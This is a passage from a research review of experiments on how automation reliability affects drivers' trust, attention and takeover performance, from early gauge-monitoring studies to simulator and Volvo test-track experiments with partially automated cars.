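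The probability of missing a single failure is also much harder to measure, because each participant contributes only one hit or miss, whereas a participant with seven failures per block contributes dozens. If 10 of 20 people miss the failure, the true miss probability could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%. Showing that it rises from 40% to 50% when a machine becomes ten times as reliable would take several hundred people in each condition.

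In the 1992 experiment, every block had sixteen malfunctions, so more reliable software left fewer for the person to detect. If people then miss a larger share, they may have learned to expect the software to succeed, or they may find rare failures harder to catch. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving two groups two software failures every ten minutes, alongside 14 successes for one group and 198 for the other. Reliability per event would be 87.5% for the first group and 99% for the second, but both would see the same number of failures per hour. In an ordinary car, reliability per event usually rises as failures per hour fall, so a driver would face both problems at once.

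In *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) combined results from 20 studies of alarms and other aids that diagnose problems, and estimated that people do worse with such an aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70%. People depended more on poor aids when they were busy, presumably because checking for themselves would have taken attention from their other work.

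The 70% figure is an average over many different tasks, not a safety limit for cars. It is based on overall performance, including when the aid was right, not just when it failed. A car that failed to brake for one in five stopped vehicles would be 80% reliable, well above the threshold.

### Competing jobs, practice and warnings

The 1993 result suggests that drivers using partial automation (Level 2) might catch failures well if they stay off their phones, so that their only task is watching the road and the car. But the people whose only task was watching the gauges still saw something happen every minute or so, and they worked in 30-minute sessions. A motorway drive may be longer and contain no failures. In driving simulators, participants with no second task have also grown drowsy while monitoring an automated car.

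When people have several tasks, eye-tracking supports the view that they shift their attention away from the automated one. Merritt and colleagues report that people who missed automation failures spent less time looking at the part of the screen that showed the automated process. Two groups of researchers moved the monitoring task to the centre of the screen, where people were already looking, but people still missed failures. Looking near the right place was not enough, which matters for cars that use the driver's gaze to measure attention.

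The complexity of the automated job also matters. In the companion experiment of 1992, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one job at a time and built small faults into the automation, such as a target that slowly drifted or a pump that switched off late. People later reported about 50% of the faults in the tracking software, 40% of those in the gauge software and only 25% of those in the fuel software, which did the most complicated job. They reported from memory, so they may have noticed more at the time. A car that can drive through a crowded junction may pose the same difficulty, because a driver has to know what the car should be doing to notice a mistake.

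The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. In Bailey and Scerbo's studies, more experience made monitoring worse, as the learned-expectation account predicts.

The review's conclusion about instructions concerns automation bias, a related problem in which people follow wrong advice from a computer or fail to act because the computer did not prompt them. Neither training nor instructions prevented this bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. The 1992 experiment provides limited evidence on complacency. Every participant had been told that the software would miss some malfunctions, but those whose software had constant reliability still missed many of them. The same instructions also told participants to concentrate on the other two jobs, so a warning without that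 advice might have worked better. Neither finding rules out that training in which people experience failures for themselves could help.

### When automation does more of the job

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments, from simulated air traffic control to decision aids, that varied how much of a task the machine did. Within each experiment, the analysts ranked the versions from least to most automated, ranked people's results from worst to best, and measured how well the two orders agreed. A correlation of 1 means that results always improved with more automation, and −1 means that they always got worse.

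| Measure | Experiments with data | Average rank correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance, while the automation works | 16 | .509 |
| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

More automation thus tended to help while it worked and to hurt when people had to take the job back. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. The harm appeared greatest when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In those cases the correlation for the return to manual control was −.90, though that figure appears to rest on only two experiments.

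These experiments varied the degree of automation, not its reliability, so they provide evidence only by analogy on whether a more reliable car makes its driver less able to step in. Drivers have less reason to stay involved when the car does more of the driving or when it fails less often, and either change may make them less able to step in. But a higher degree of automation also takes over part of the physical work of driving, which greater reliability alone does not do.

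The length of time under automation may matter too. In their companion experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues had people work by hand for ten minutes, with automation for ten, and by hand again for ten, four times over. They found no significant loss in performance when people returned to working by hand. Each job had only six people in its automated group, but the result suggests that brief periods of automation need not leave people unable to resume.

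More broadly, researchers disagree about whether such experiments predict anything about skilled people at work. The engineer David Kaber acknowledged that the results of individual experiments on levels of automation conflict, but defended the approach as convenient for designers and the best that researchers could offer them. He wanted finer distinctions between levels and cited SAE's levels of driving automation as a sign that the idea was useful.

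Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that the approach has not shown its value in 65 years and that adding detail will not fix it. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who were not students, and to these they added their own study of licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator. Routine performance improved with more automation in only one of the five, a study of airline pilots. Situation awareness showed no relation to the degree of automation in three, and it improved with more automation in the nuclear study.

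They also argue that real equipment does not fit on a single scale. Several airlines wrote rules based on fixed levels of automation, then revised them after finding that pilots switch the parts of an autopilot on and off in different combinations. Similarly, Jamieson and Skraaning note that SAE's scale for cars leaves out automatic emergency braking, even though such braking also controls the car's speed.

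Their objection is a good reason not to apply the average correlations to a cockpit or a control room, but it is weaker evidence that skilled people are safe from the effect. Only one of the five studies in their comparison measured how people performed when they had to return to manual control, and it found no relation. The ranking method also counts any difference that was not statistically significant as no difference, so small experiments with expensive professionals will tend to score zero. Like the students, most motorists have had far less training in supervising automation than a nuclear operator or an airline pilot.

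### From gauges to roads

A laboratory task lets an experimenter set reliability exactly and count every failure, including those nobody noticed. On the road, a harmless failure may leave no record. The gauge experiments also held the warnings constant, since the green light stayed on through every failure. Their comparison of steady with changing reliability therefore has fewer confounding factors than most comparisons between cars.

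Driving differs from the gauge experiments in its stakes, cues and time limits. A driver who misses a stopped lorry may die, while a participant who misses a wandering pointer loses nothing, so under rational sampling the driver should look more often. Drivers can also see brake lights ahead or feel the car drift, whereas participants had only a pointer among three others to go on. However, ten seconds is a generous allowance for responding to a silent failure in traffic.

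The response also differs between the laboratory and the road. People in the laboratory only had to press one of four keys to correct a gauge, but a driver may have to judge whether to brake or steer, check the next lane, and control the car while doing so. A driver who detects a failure as quickly as someone in the laboratory could therefore still crash.

The experiments also required people to track the target and manage the fuel, and scored them on both tasks, whereas drivers choose whether to pick up a phone and may put it down when traffic gets heavier. The results could therefore overstate how much drivers neglect to monitor the automation. They could also understate it, because a film can hold a person's attention better than a fuel gauge.

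The benefit of changing reliability may be the hardest finding to apply to driving. The people whose software changed every ten minutes could see the change, because the software left two failures in one block and seven in the next. A car's reliability also varies with the weather, the road and the traffic, but drivers may not see the difference and so may not stay as alert. If a car fails once in 100,000 km on dry roads and once in 20,000 km in rain, few drivers will cover enough wet kilometres to notice that it is five times as likely to fail in the rain.

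## Simulator experiments that vary the system's reliability

In a driving simulator, a person sits at a steering wheel in front of screens that show a moving road. Researchers can make the simulated car fail as often as they like without hurting anyone. They can therefore give one group of drivers a more reliable car and a similar group a less reliable one, and compare what the drivers do.

In some experiments, the more reliable car handles more hazards by itself. In others, it drives the same way, but its warnings and messages are correct more often. Better driving gives people less reason to watch the road, which could slow their responses, while more accurate warnings give them less reason to doubt a warning, which could make their responses faster.

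### A car that copes and a car that asks for help

*Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control* (Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, 2017) reports a University of Iowa experiment in which 20 people used two versions of a car with conditional automation (Level 3). Participants sat in a real car cab inside a moving dome, so they could feel the car brake or swerve even while looking down. After a short practice, each person drove for 30 minutes with each version. Half used the more capable version first.

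Both drives contained a work zone, a stretch with missing lane lines, a sharp curve, a slow vehicle ahead and a planned motorway exit. The more capable version handled the first three by itself and requested a takeover only for the slow vehicle and the exit. The less capable version requested a takeover for all five, so its drivers faced four unplanned requests in half an hour instead of one.

While the car drove, participants answered trivia questions on a tablet and could earn a $15 bonus for a high score. Every few minutes they also answered an on-screen survey about how comfortable they felt, which the researchers treated as an early sign of trust. The 20 drivers fell into three groups. Some felt comfortable from the start and stayed that way. Some began uneasy, relaxed within the first few surveys and then levelled off. The rest grew steadily more comfortable throughout the practice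 and both main drives. The researchers could not link these patterns to age, gender or which version people drove first.

After each drive, participants also rated how comfortable they had been when switching the automation on, riding along, taking back control, and regaining control after the automation failed. None of the four ratings differed significantly between the two versions. The researchers had expected the extra requests to damage trust. Perhaps 20 people were too few to detect the damage, or perhaps drivers don't think of a timely request as a failure.

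Schwarz, Gaspar and Brown (2019) reported in a later article on the experiment, *The effect of reliability on drivers' trust and behavior in conditional automation*, that reliability affected several measures of drivers' behaviour, most notably gaze. What drivers learned in the first drive carried over into the second, especially among those over 25, and most of all among the women in that group. Drivers whose car had steered itself through a work zone in the first drive might not have expected a request to take over there in the second.

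The effect on gaze is hard to interpret because takeover requests make people look up. A version that issues more requests will draw more looks at the road even if its drivers are no more watchful between requests. The trivia game also leaves little room for greater reliability to reduce attention further, because people who want the bonus will look down for most of the drive whichever version they have.

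The experiment provides even less evidence on whether reliability slows takeovers. Drivers took 4.1 seconds on average to respond to the unplanned requests, but most of those requests came from the less capable version. Only the slow vehicle led to an unplanned request in both drives, for which the more capable version gave 10 seconds' warning and the less capable version gave 5. Drivers with half the time have good reason to respond sooner, so a comparison between the versions would mix the effect of reliability with the effect of urgency. Drivers had 30 seconds' warning before the exit in both drives, but they knew about it in advance and many waited. The largest group took over after about 22 seconds, shortly after the third and most urgent alert sounded.

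In their experiment, Schwarz and colleagues left out cases in which the car fails to ask for help, which they called a particularly concerning type of failure. If a driver had ignored a request, the car would have slowed down and pulled over by itself, though this never happened. A participant who never looked at the road between requests would have come to no harm.

### The 15 to 25 seconds after a takeover

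The most useful finding for other researchers may be how slowly drivers recovered after taking over, which has little to do with reliability. Drivers pressed the brake or the button within about five seconds, but Schwarz and colleagues estimated that their gaze often took 20 seconds or more to return to normal, and that their steering could remain unusually variable for up to 30 seconds. The researchers concluded that for 15 to 25 seconds after taking over, a driver may be in control of the car without being fully ready for another hazard. Schwarz, Brown and colleagues (2016) noted in a fuller report on the project that younger drivers looked back at the road significantly sooner.

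The way the researchers measured gaze probably accounts for part of this delay. They calculated the share of time that drivers looked at the road ahead over a running window of 17 seconds, and estimated when that share would reach 70%. If the window covers the previous 17 seconds, a driver who had been looking at the road 10% of the time and then looked at it continuously would still take about 11 seconds to reach 70%. For drivers who never reached 70%, the researchers extended a straight line through the data, which could give very long times.

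The delay still matters for judging takeovers, because a driver who brakes after four seconds has technically taken over but may not have checked the mirrors or noticed a motorcycle in the next lane. Studies that report only the time of the first response do not capture this. However, Schwarz and colleagues reported the delay for both versions together, so their result does not show whether drivers recover more slowly when the car is more reliable.

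### When the car's messages are more accurate

Taylor, Wang and Jeon (2023), in *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust*, varied the accuracy of the messages drivers heard but not how the car drove. A small humanoid robot on the dashboard told 30 drivers about events such as fog or construction work and asked them to take over. Half the drivers heard only true information. For the other half, one of every three pieces of information about an event was false.

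Drivers with the accurate robot took control an average of 1.5 seconds after it finished asking, compared with 2.5 seconds for those with the inaccurate one. With 15 people in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.8 seconds. More reliable information went with faster takeovers, whereas someone worried about the effects of reliability might expect slower ones.

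Taylor and colleagues suggest that drivers who had heard false information looked around for confirmation before acting. This is a sensible guess, but they did not track gaze to test it. If a robot reports fog when the sky is clear, most people will want to know what is happening before they take the wheel.

The drivers' stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups. They ignored only 9 of the robot's 240 requests. Drivers with the inaccurate robot ignored more requests, but only when it gave a brief message and waited for questions. When it explained its reasons without prompting, the groups complied about equally often, even though some of those reasons were false. A related experiment, *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, also found no significant effect of reliability on compliance with takeover requests, though people rated the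 more reliable agents as more intelligent.

Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust*, split 30 people, nearly all students, into groups whose car gave correct advice 100%, 75% or 50% of the time. In each of 16 short trials, the car drove through fog towards a junction while the participant played a word game on a second screen. Seven seconds before the junction, a display replaced the game and showed whether the car had detected someone and whether it recommended braking or driving on. The participant then pressed one key to brake or another to drive on.

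| Correct advice | Trust (1 to 5) | Self-rated situation awareness (1 to 5) | Approximate response time | Trials in which people followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.05 | 2.74 | 1.0 s | 100% |
| 75% | 3.40 | 3.05 | 1.3 s | 76% |
| 50% | 3.09 | 3.26 | 1.6 s | 52% |

With more reliable advice, people trusted it more and responded faster, but rated their own awareness of the situation lower. One participant who received 100% reliable advice said that by the last few trials she had virtually stopped looking at the road and just followed the suggestions. The experiment comes close to showing the full chain from reliability to trust to inattention.

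The last column of the table is less informative about trust than it appears. Participants followed the advice almost exactly as often as it was right, and they chose correctly in 98% of trials overall, so those in the 75% and 50% groups must have been checking the junction themselves and rejecting bad advice. They may have responded more slowly simply because it takes time to notice that the advice on the screen doesn't match the road.

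People in the 100% group never received bad advice, so they could get every trial right without looking at the road. The experiment therefore cannot show how much their lower awareness would have hurt their performance when the advice was wrong. Giving every group one wrong suggestion at the end would have been a much better test.

Li and colleagues highlight the negative link between trust and situation awareness because earlier studies had found that people who understood the situation better also trusted the car more. But the link comes from comparing groups, so it does not show that the more trusting people within a group were less aware. The questionnaire also includes items on topics such as concentration and how complex the situation is, and people whose car is wrong half the time may rate these higher without knowing any more about the traffic.

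The analysis also makes the results look more certain than they are, because it treated 480 trials as independent although only ten people experienced each level of reliability. The difference in trust is large enough that it would probably still appear in a stricter analysis, but the difference in awareness might not.

Before each trial, a message told participants how reliable the car was. Half the messages described its chance of success and half its chance of failure. This difference in framing did not affect any of the measures, and several participants said they hadn't noticed it. However, people in the 100% group read before every trial that the car was almost certain to succeed, so some of their trust may have come from the messages rather than the car's performance.

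### Do reliable warnings and reliable driving have opposite effects?

Researchers who study alarms distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is doing nothing when none sounds. This distinction could explain how takeovers can be faster even though monitoring is worse. Accurate warnings should speed up compliance, because drivers don't hesitate over whether to believe them. A car that seldom requires intervention should encourage reliance, making its driver slow to notice a problem when no warning comes.

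*Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust* (Chen and Liu, 2025) allows a partial test, because some of the failures it studied were silent. Sixty people aged 20 to 30 each completed six 18-minute drives at up to 70 km/h. About once a minute, the car had to judge whether there was an obstacle ahead. It got 93%, 80% or 60% of these judgements right, so it made one, three or six errors per drive. In three drives the errors were false alarms, and in the other three they were misses, in which an obstacle appeared and the car gave no warning. Half the participants had to search for a Q among 99 Os on a tablet when they felt it was safe.

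When the car missed an obstacle, drivers took control an average of 0.65 seconds later than when it warned them. Among drivers who had the tablet task and a car that was right 93% of the time, the difference was 1.6 seconds (6.1 seconds without a warning and 4.5 with one). At 70 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in 1.6 seconds.

Drivers who had come to depend on the warning would respond this way, but each person in that condition met only one silent failure, so the estimate comes from about 30 responses. Chen and Liu do not report testing whether the gap between responses to silent and warned failures was significantly larger at 93% reliability than at lower levels. Most of the delay could come from the tablet, since anyone looking at it will take longer to notice an obstacle without a warning. The gap could also widen if accurate warnings made drivers respond faster to warned failures,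 even if their response to silent ones stayed the same.

The idea that drivers respond sooner to warnings they believe has better support. After the car missed an obstacle, drivers were 0.41 seconds slower to take over at the next warning. If the miss had only made them watch the road more closely, they should have been faster. Perhaps they did watch more closely but also wanted to see the danger for themselves before acting, as Taylor and colleagues suggest their drivers did.

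However, drivers in this experiment had to change lanes themselves to avoid every real obstacle, so a more reliable car gave better warnings but did no more of the driving. The experiment therefore tests what happens when a trusted alarm fails, and provides little evidence about a car that drives so well that people stop watching.

*How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) provides evidence that better driving reduces monitoring. Forty people rode on a simulated motorway in a car with conditional automation and YouTube on a tablet. In the first drive, the weather was sunny and the car drove very reliably. In the second, it rained heavily, the car occasionally drifted towards the lane marking, and participants believed that half their pay depended on how the drive went. They trusted the car less, drove by hand more and watched the road more in the second drive. The experimenters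 changed the weather, the car and the money together, so it isn't clear how much the drifting contributed.

In a third drive, the car swerved into the next lane twice, for about 20 seconds each time. Drivers watched more as soon as a swerve began and less as soon as it ended, but their trust took longer to recover. Their attention seems to have followed what the car was doing at that moment more closely than it followed their trust. This is reassuring only for failures that a driver can feel or see.

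Other studies have looked for a link between trust and attention without changing reliability. In *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more looked at a tablet sooner and at the central mirror later. According to *Do you trust me?*, earlier studies found that people with more trust took longer to take over. These correlations could mean that trust makes drivers less ready, but people who trust cars easily may also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they normally drive.

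A better experiment would vary the car's reliability and its warnings separately. The car would handle 19 of 20 hazards for half the participants and 10 of 20 for the rest, asking for help in good time with the others. Then every car would fail to brake for the same stopped lorry, with a warning in only half the cases. If the explanation is right, drivers of the more reliable car should respond later mainly when there is no warning. None of the experiments described here used this design.

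### False alarms and missed hazards

In driving simulators, false alarms seem to damage trust less than misses do. Chen and Liu found that, at 80% and 60% reliability, people trusted cars that gave false alarms significantly more than cars that missed obstacles. A false alarm also had no significant effect on how quickly people took over at the next warning. Earlier research often found that false alarms damage trust more than misses do, because people learn to ignore a system that repeatedly gives them.

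The most obvious reason is that a miss is more dangerous. A driver who swerves around an obstacle at the last moment has good reason to distrust the car, while a needless takeover request is only a nuisance. Participants interviewed by Li and colleagues said that hitting a pedestrian seemed much worse than stopping at an empty junction.

Li and colleagues also report higher trust after false alarms, but their data are weak evidence for it. They counted every trial with an empty junction as a "false alarm" event and every trial with a pedestrian as a "miss" event, whether or not the car made a mistake. Trust differed between the two by only about 0.1 on a five-point scale. Self-rated situation awareness was higher when there was a pedestrian, but this was equally true in the 100% group, whose car never made an error. A person stepping towards the road probably caught people's attention, so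 this difference isn't evidence of how drivers respond to errors.

Real drivers also experience errors very differently from simulator participants. In Chen and Liu's simulator, misses were as common as false alarms, and participants rated their trust after every event. Misses are much harder to notice on the road, so a car that misses hazards could keep its driver's trust until the first serious incident, while one that gives many false alarms could lose it. A few 18-minute drives are also too short to show whether people start ignoring warnings after months of false ones.

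### Drivers who expect failures

If rare failures are the main reason drivers stop paying attention, frequent failures should keep them alert. *The effects of driving with different levels of unreliable automation* (De Winter, Stanton and colleagues, 2016) reports two experiments, with 24 and 27 people, in which an event required the driver to step in about every three minutes. The researchers told participants in advance that the automation might fail. The "levels" in the title are degrees of automation, from manual driving to a car that controlled both speed and steering, so the experiments did not compare different levels of reliability.

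With more automation, people generally found driving less physically demanding and did better on a side task, pressing a button when a shape changed on the screen. However, they found automatic speed control frustrating. In the second experiment, 17 of the 27 participants wrote that full automation made them complacent or distracted, even though each drive lasted only about six minutes and contained two emergencies. So people can notice themselves becoming less attentive even when the automation is far less reliable than any system on sale.

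Drivers still responded quickly when the problem was obvious. When a large red stop sign appeared on the screen, they braked after about 0.9 seconds, both by hand and with full automation. When the car ahead braked hard, they took 1.0 seconds with full automation and 1.5 seconds by hand. This difference does not show that automation improved their reactions, because the automated car followed at about 21 metres, while people driving by hand left about 40 metres on average and had less need to brake at once.

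Drivers did much worse when the failure was easy to overlook. At two junctions in the first experiment, the automated car slowed for a red light as usual, but the automation switched off 12 to 20 metres before the junction, while the car was still rolling at 11 km/h. This left the driver roughly four to six seconds to brake. Of the 24 drivers, eight ran a red light with full automation, ten with a version that took over only around junctions, and four when driving by hand. The car had already begun to slow as drivers expected, so they had little reason to think it would not stop.

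These results suggest that frequent failures do not guarantee a watchful driver, at least when a failure looks like normal driving. But there was no group whose car failed less often, so the results cannot show whether greater reliability would have made drivers less watchful.

### Which outcomes changed with reliability

There is stronger evidence that reliability makes people trust a car more than that it makes them respond later. When the car gave a warning or advice, people responded faster if the system was more reliable. The best sign of a harmful delay is the 1.6-second gap in Chen and Liu's experiment, but that gap is between silent failures and warned ones, and only for drivers doing a tablet task. None of these experiments establishes that people respond later to the same silent failure because the car had driven more reliably beforehand.

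| Outcome | Result with higher reliability | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or comfort | Higher trust for Li and colleagues and Chen and Liu; no significant difference for Schwarz and colleagues or Taylor and colleagues | Moderate for accurate advice and warnings, weak for better driving |
| Gaze | Changed for Schwarz and colleagues | Weak, because takeover requests also make drivers look up |
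| Situation awareness | Lower self-ratings for Li and colleagues | Weak, with ten people at each level and no test of what they had noticed |
| Response to a warning or advice | Faster for Li and colleagues and Taylor and colleagues | Moderate, though the groups were small |
| Response to a silent failure | Large delay compared with warned takeovers at 93% reliability for Chen and Liu | Weak, with one such failure per driver and no reported test against lower reliability |

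## Experiments in which a near-faultless system fails once

In most simulator experiments that varied reliability, drivers faced an error or a request for help every few minutes, whereas the owner of a car with reliable automation may drive for months without one. Other researchers have therefore let people ride for about half an hour in a car that makes almost no mistakes, then staged a single event that the driver had to handle.

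These experiments focus on a single failure because people tend to respond worst to a system's first failure and to be on guard afterwards. Human-factors researchers call this the first-failure effect. The experiments show how badly people respond to a failure they had no recent reason to expect. But they usually lack a comparison group whose car failed more often, so they cannot show how much of the poor response is due to the car's reliability.

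### The Volvo test-track experiments

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments of this kind with 106 drivers. All worked for Volvo Cars, but none helped to develop automated driving or worked as a test driver. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 on a test track near Gothenburg with no other traffic. The car steered itself and kept a constant distance behind another XC90, which a robot drove at up to 70 km/h. Two members of the research team rode along, one as a backup driver.

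After 30 minutes, the lead car swerved around an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. Drivers could see the object briefly from a bend, 11 to 14 seconds before they reached it (published accounts differ), and then the lead car hid it again. The object was about three seconds away when the lead car swerved.

At 70 km/h, a car covers about 58 metres in three seconds and needs about 24 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who began to brake within about 1.8 seconds of the swerve could stop in time, and one who steered instead could start a little later. That is enough time for a driver who already intends to act, but it leaves little time to wait and see what the car will do.

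In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that they would ride in a self-driving car designed to manage the whole drive. They asked the drivers to supervise it anyway, but to keep their hands off the wheel and not use a phone. The drivers received no reminders to watch the road. All 30 looked away for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds. One gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the inflatable car appeared.

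In this experiment the car braked by itself two seconds before impact, so nobody crashed. Six drivers steered away, but only one did so before the braking began. Sixteen did nothing and felt no urge to act, and the most common reason they gave was that they trusted the car.

Drivers may override correct and safe braking if they expected the car to do something else. Four of the six who steered said they had wanted the car to follow the lead car into the oncoming lane. One of these four complained that the car had braked too late, and another that it had no need to stop because the other lane was clear. The other two of the six were not aware that they had steered at all.

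In the other two experiments, the car neither braked for the object nor gave any warning. The 16 drivers in the second experiment first read a two-page manual explaining that the car's sensors had limits and that drivers had to supervise the car continuously, as in normal driving. A message appeared on the instrument display if they looked away for too long. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted slowly into the next lane. Six drivers did nothing, and the car returned to its lane by itself after 8 to 18 seconds. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the rubbish bag.

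The 60 drivers in the third experiment received half an hour of training, in most cases in a classroom some days earlier. They were told that the car did not detect objects on the road, and the training covered a scenario in which the driver has to brake or steer around one. All of them received reminders to watch the road, and half also received reminders to hold the wheel, but 16 of the 60 still crashed.

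| Preparation and reminders | Object | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual; reminders to watch the road | Rubbish bag | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road | Inflatable car | 15 | 3 (20%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Rubbish bag | 15 | 4 (27%) |
| Training; reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | Inflatable car | 15 | 5 (33%) |

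Across these groups, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The differences between the groups were not significant, but with about 15 drivers in each, only a very large difference could have reached significance.

The event was more realistic than one on a screen, but the drivers knew they were in a study on an empty track with a backup driver in the car. Some who hit the bag said that it was a controlled test and that hitting the bag probably wouldn't have been dangerous. Two of the five said they had decided not to intervene. People might take more care around a real stationary car. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other drivers would.

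### Looking at the object without acting

Drivers who got reminders did look at the road more: 93% of the time between 10 and 15 seconds before the object, compared with 76% for those without. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues later reviewed videos of the 76 drivers for *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021) and found that all but one looked at the road throughout the last two seconds, so a monitoring system based on gaze would have classified nearly everyone who crashed as attentive.

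Victor and colleagues conclude that these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer, but didn't because "I thought the car would steer away from the bag". Of the 16 drivers who crashed in the third experiment, 11 said they had realised too late that they needed to act. A separate analysis of the interviews, which Pipkorn and colleagues cite, found that 95% of those who crashed had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them otherwise.

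This fits the learned-expectation account, in which a driver sees nothing unusual in the approach until the car should have responded. Pipkorn and colleagues also cite a simulator experiment by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues in which adaptive cruise control failed silently as the car ahead braked. Drivers using it braked later than drivers using ordinary cruise control, which never slows for traffic.

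The timing of drivers' reactions in the Volvo experiments supports the same explanation. Pipkorn and colleagues found that the first sign of surprise, such as a changed expression or a craned neck, came about 7.5 seconds before drivers reached the object, whether they reported high or low trust in the car. But the high-trust drivers began to steer a median of 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with a median of 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. At 1.1 seconds, the object was about 21 metres away, too close for the car to stop in time. Both groups seem to have noticed something at about the same time, but the high-trust drivers waited longer before steering.

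However, some drivers may have crashed partly because they did not notice the object. Ten of the 21 who crashed said they had not seen it until the lead car swerved, even though they had been looking towards it when it first came into view. Victor and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may have looked at the object without taking it in, but think it more likely that they were paying attention and made the wrong prediction. Interviews after a crash cannot settle this, since drivers may not remember what they saw or may prefer to blame the car.

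In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away from the road at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the object. Those glances may have used up part of the three seconds some drivers had. "Eyes on the object" is therefore a more accurate description of the moment of the crash than of the approach.

### Trust ratings and crashes

After the event, drivers rated how far they had trusted the car to handle it, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The drivers who crashed gave an average of 6.2, and the others gave 3.8. Pipkorn and colleagues divided the drivers by these ratings:

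| Trust in the car to handle the event | Drivers | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Middle | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

Every driver who crashed reported high trust, but so did 25 drivers who did not crash. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that whether high-trust drivers crashed depended on how early they noticed the object. Those who avoided it tended to show surprise sooner, although this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the 26 low-trust drivers crashed, but with so few drivers, the true crash rate at low trust could still be as high as about 13%.

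The trust ratings are harder to interpret because people gave them after the event. Drivers who had just grabbed the wheel may have concluded that they didn't trust the car, and those who did nothing may have explained their inaction as trust, even if both groups had felt the same about the car a minute earlier. Pipkorn and colleagues accept that the outcome might have influenced the answers and treat the link between trust and response as an association.

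Changing people's trust before the drive can better test whether trust itself causes crashes. Körber, Baseler and Bengler did this in 2018 by varying how they introduced an automated car to drivers. Pipkorn and colleagues report that higher trust led to more collisions. The experiment also shows that trust doesn't depend only on reliability, since an introduction can raise it before the drive begins.

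### Warning signs during the first half hour

If drivers who are likely to crash behave differently beforehand, a car might be able to identify them. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) looked for such differences in the complete drives of 54 of the Volvo participants. Drivers were more likely to crash if they looked at the road ahead too little, kept their gaze concentrated on the centre of the road, or responded slowly to reminders.

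A driver who stares straight ahead and hardly moves their eyes may be thinking about something else, so staring, like looking too little, can be a sign of inattention. A system that rewards drivers for facing forwards would count such a driver as attentive.

Looking at the road too little was the most common pattern, found in 70% of the drivers who crashed. Most of those who crashed with their eyes on the object had watched the road too little during the previous half hour, so poor monitoring and wrong expectations may have occurred together. Trust may have led drivers to look less, or drivers who looked less may have seen fewer situations in which they might have needed to intervene.

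Tivesten and colleagues combined the three patterns in an algorithm that identified, with very high accuracy, the drivers who crashed. They propose that a car with an eye tracker could use it to detect disengaged drivers and then reduce or switch off the assistance. However, an algorithm that learns from 54 drivers and at most 21 crashes can easily pick up quirks of that group. It would need testing on new drivers, preferably in traffic, before anyone could rely on it.

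Requiring drivers to keep their hands on the wheel made little difference to how many crashed or when they began to steer. In the third experiment, 9 of the 30 drivers with this requirement crashed, compared with 7 of the 30 without it. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers with the requirement began to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object and the others 1.6 seconds before, a difference that could be due to chance. Keeping hands on the wheel saves the time needed to reach for it, but it doesn't help a driver who is waiting for the car to act.

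A hand on the wheel may matter more if the car starts to steer wrongly, because the driver can feel the wheel turn and may resist it by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras, Cannon and Green in which drivers corrected a lane drift that came without warning more successfully if the car required them to hold the wheel when they ignored reminders to look at the road. They also note that holding the wheel makes it harder to use a phone. Their own result therefore applies only to an obstacle straight ahead.

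### The missing comparison group

Victor and colleagues say their results confirm that the better the automation, the less attention drivers pay and the less able they are to resume control. Their experiments do not test this, because none compared better automation with worse. Drivers may have learned during the thirty faultless minutes to expect the car to cope, but some may have expected it from the start.

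One driver trusted the car because it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far", and others mentioned how steadily it kept its lane and its distance. But several assumed that a car with this technology would handle an obstacle. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment thought that a car that couldn't handle an obstacle wasn't ready for use. A driver who believes this would probably have responded the same way after only five minutes of driving.

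Drivers in the second experiment had seen the car make a mistake, the lane drift, a quarter of an hour before they reached the bag. Five of the 16 hit the bag, compared with 4 of the 15 drivers in the third experiment who had a similar set-up but no drift. Seeing one failure therefore brought no obvious benefit, but the comparison is rough because both groups were very small and the second group had also received more training. Drivers may also have dismissed the drift as harmless, since the car corrected it if they did nothing. Victor and colleagues suggest that experiencing one kind of problem may not prepare people for another, or that trust may recover within 15 minutes.

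Without a less reliable car for comparison, we cannot tell whether the more reliable one leads to fewer crashes overall. Drivers of a car that made frequent small errors might have missed 10% of such objects rather than 28%. The reliable car would then have fewer crashes only if it met objects it cannot handle less than about a third as often. If those drivers would also have missed 28%, every improvement in reliability would reduce crashes in proportion.

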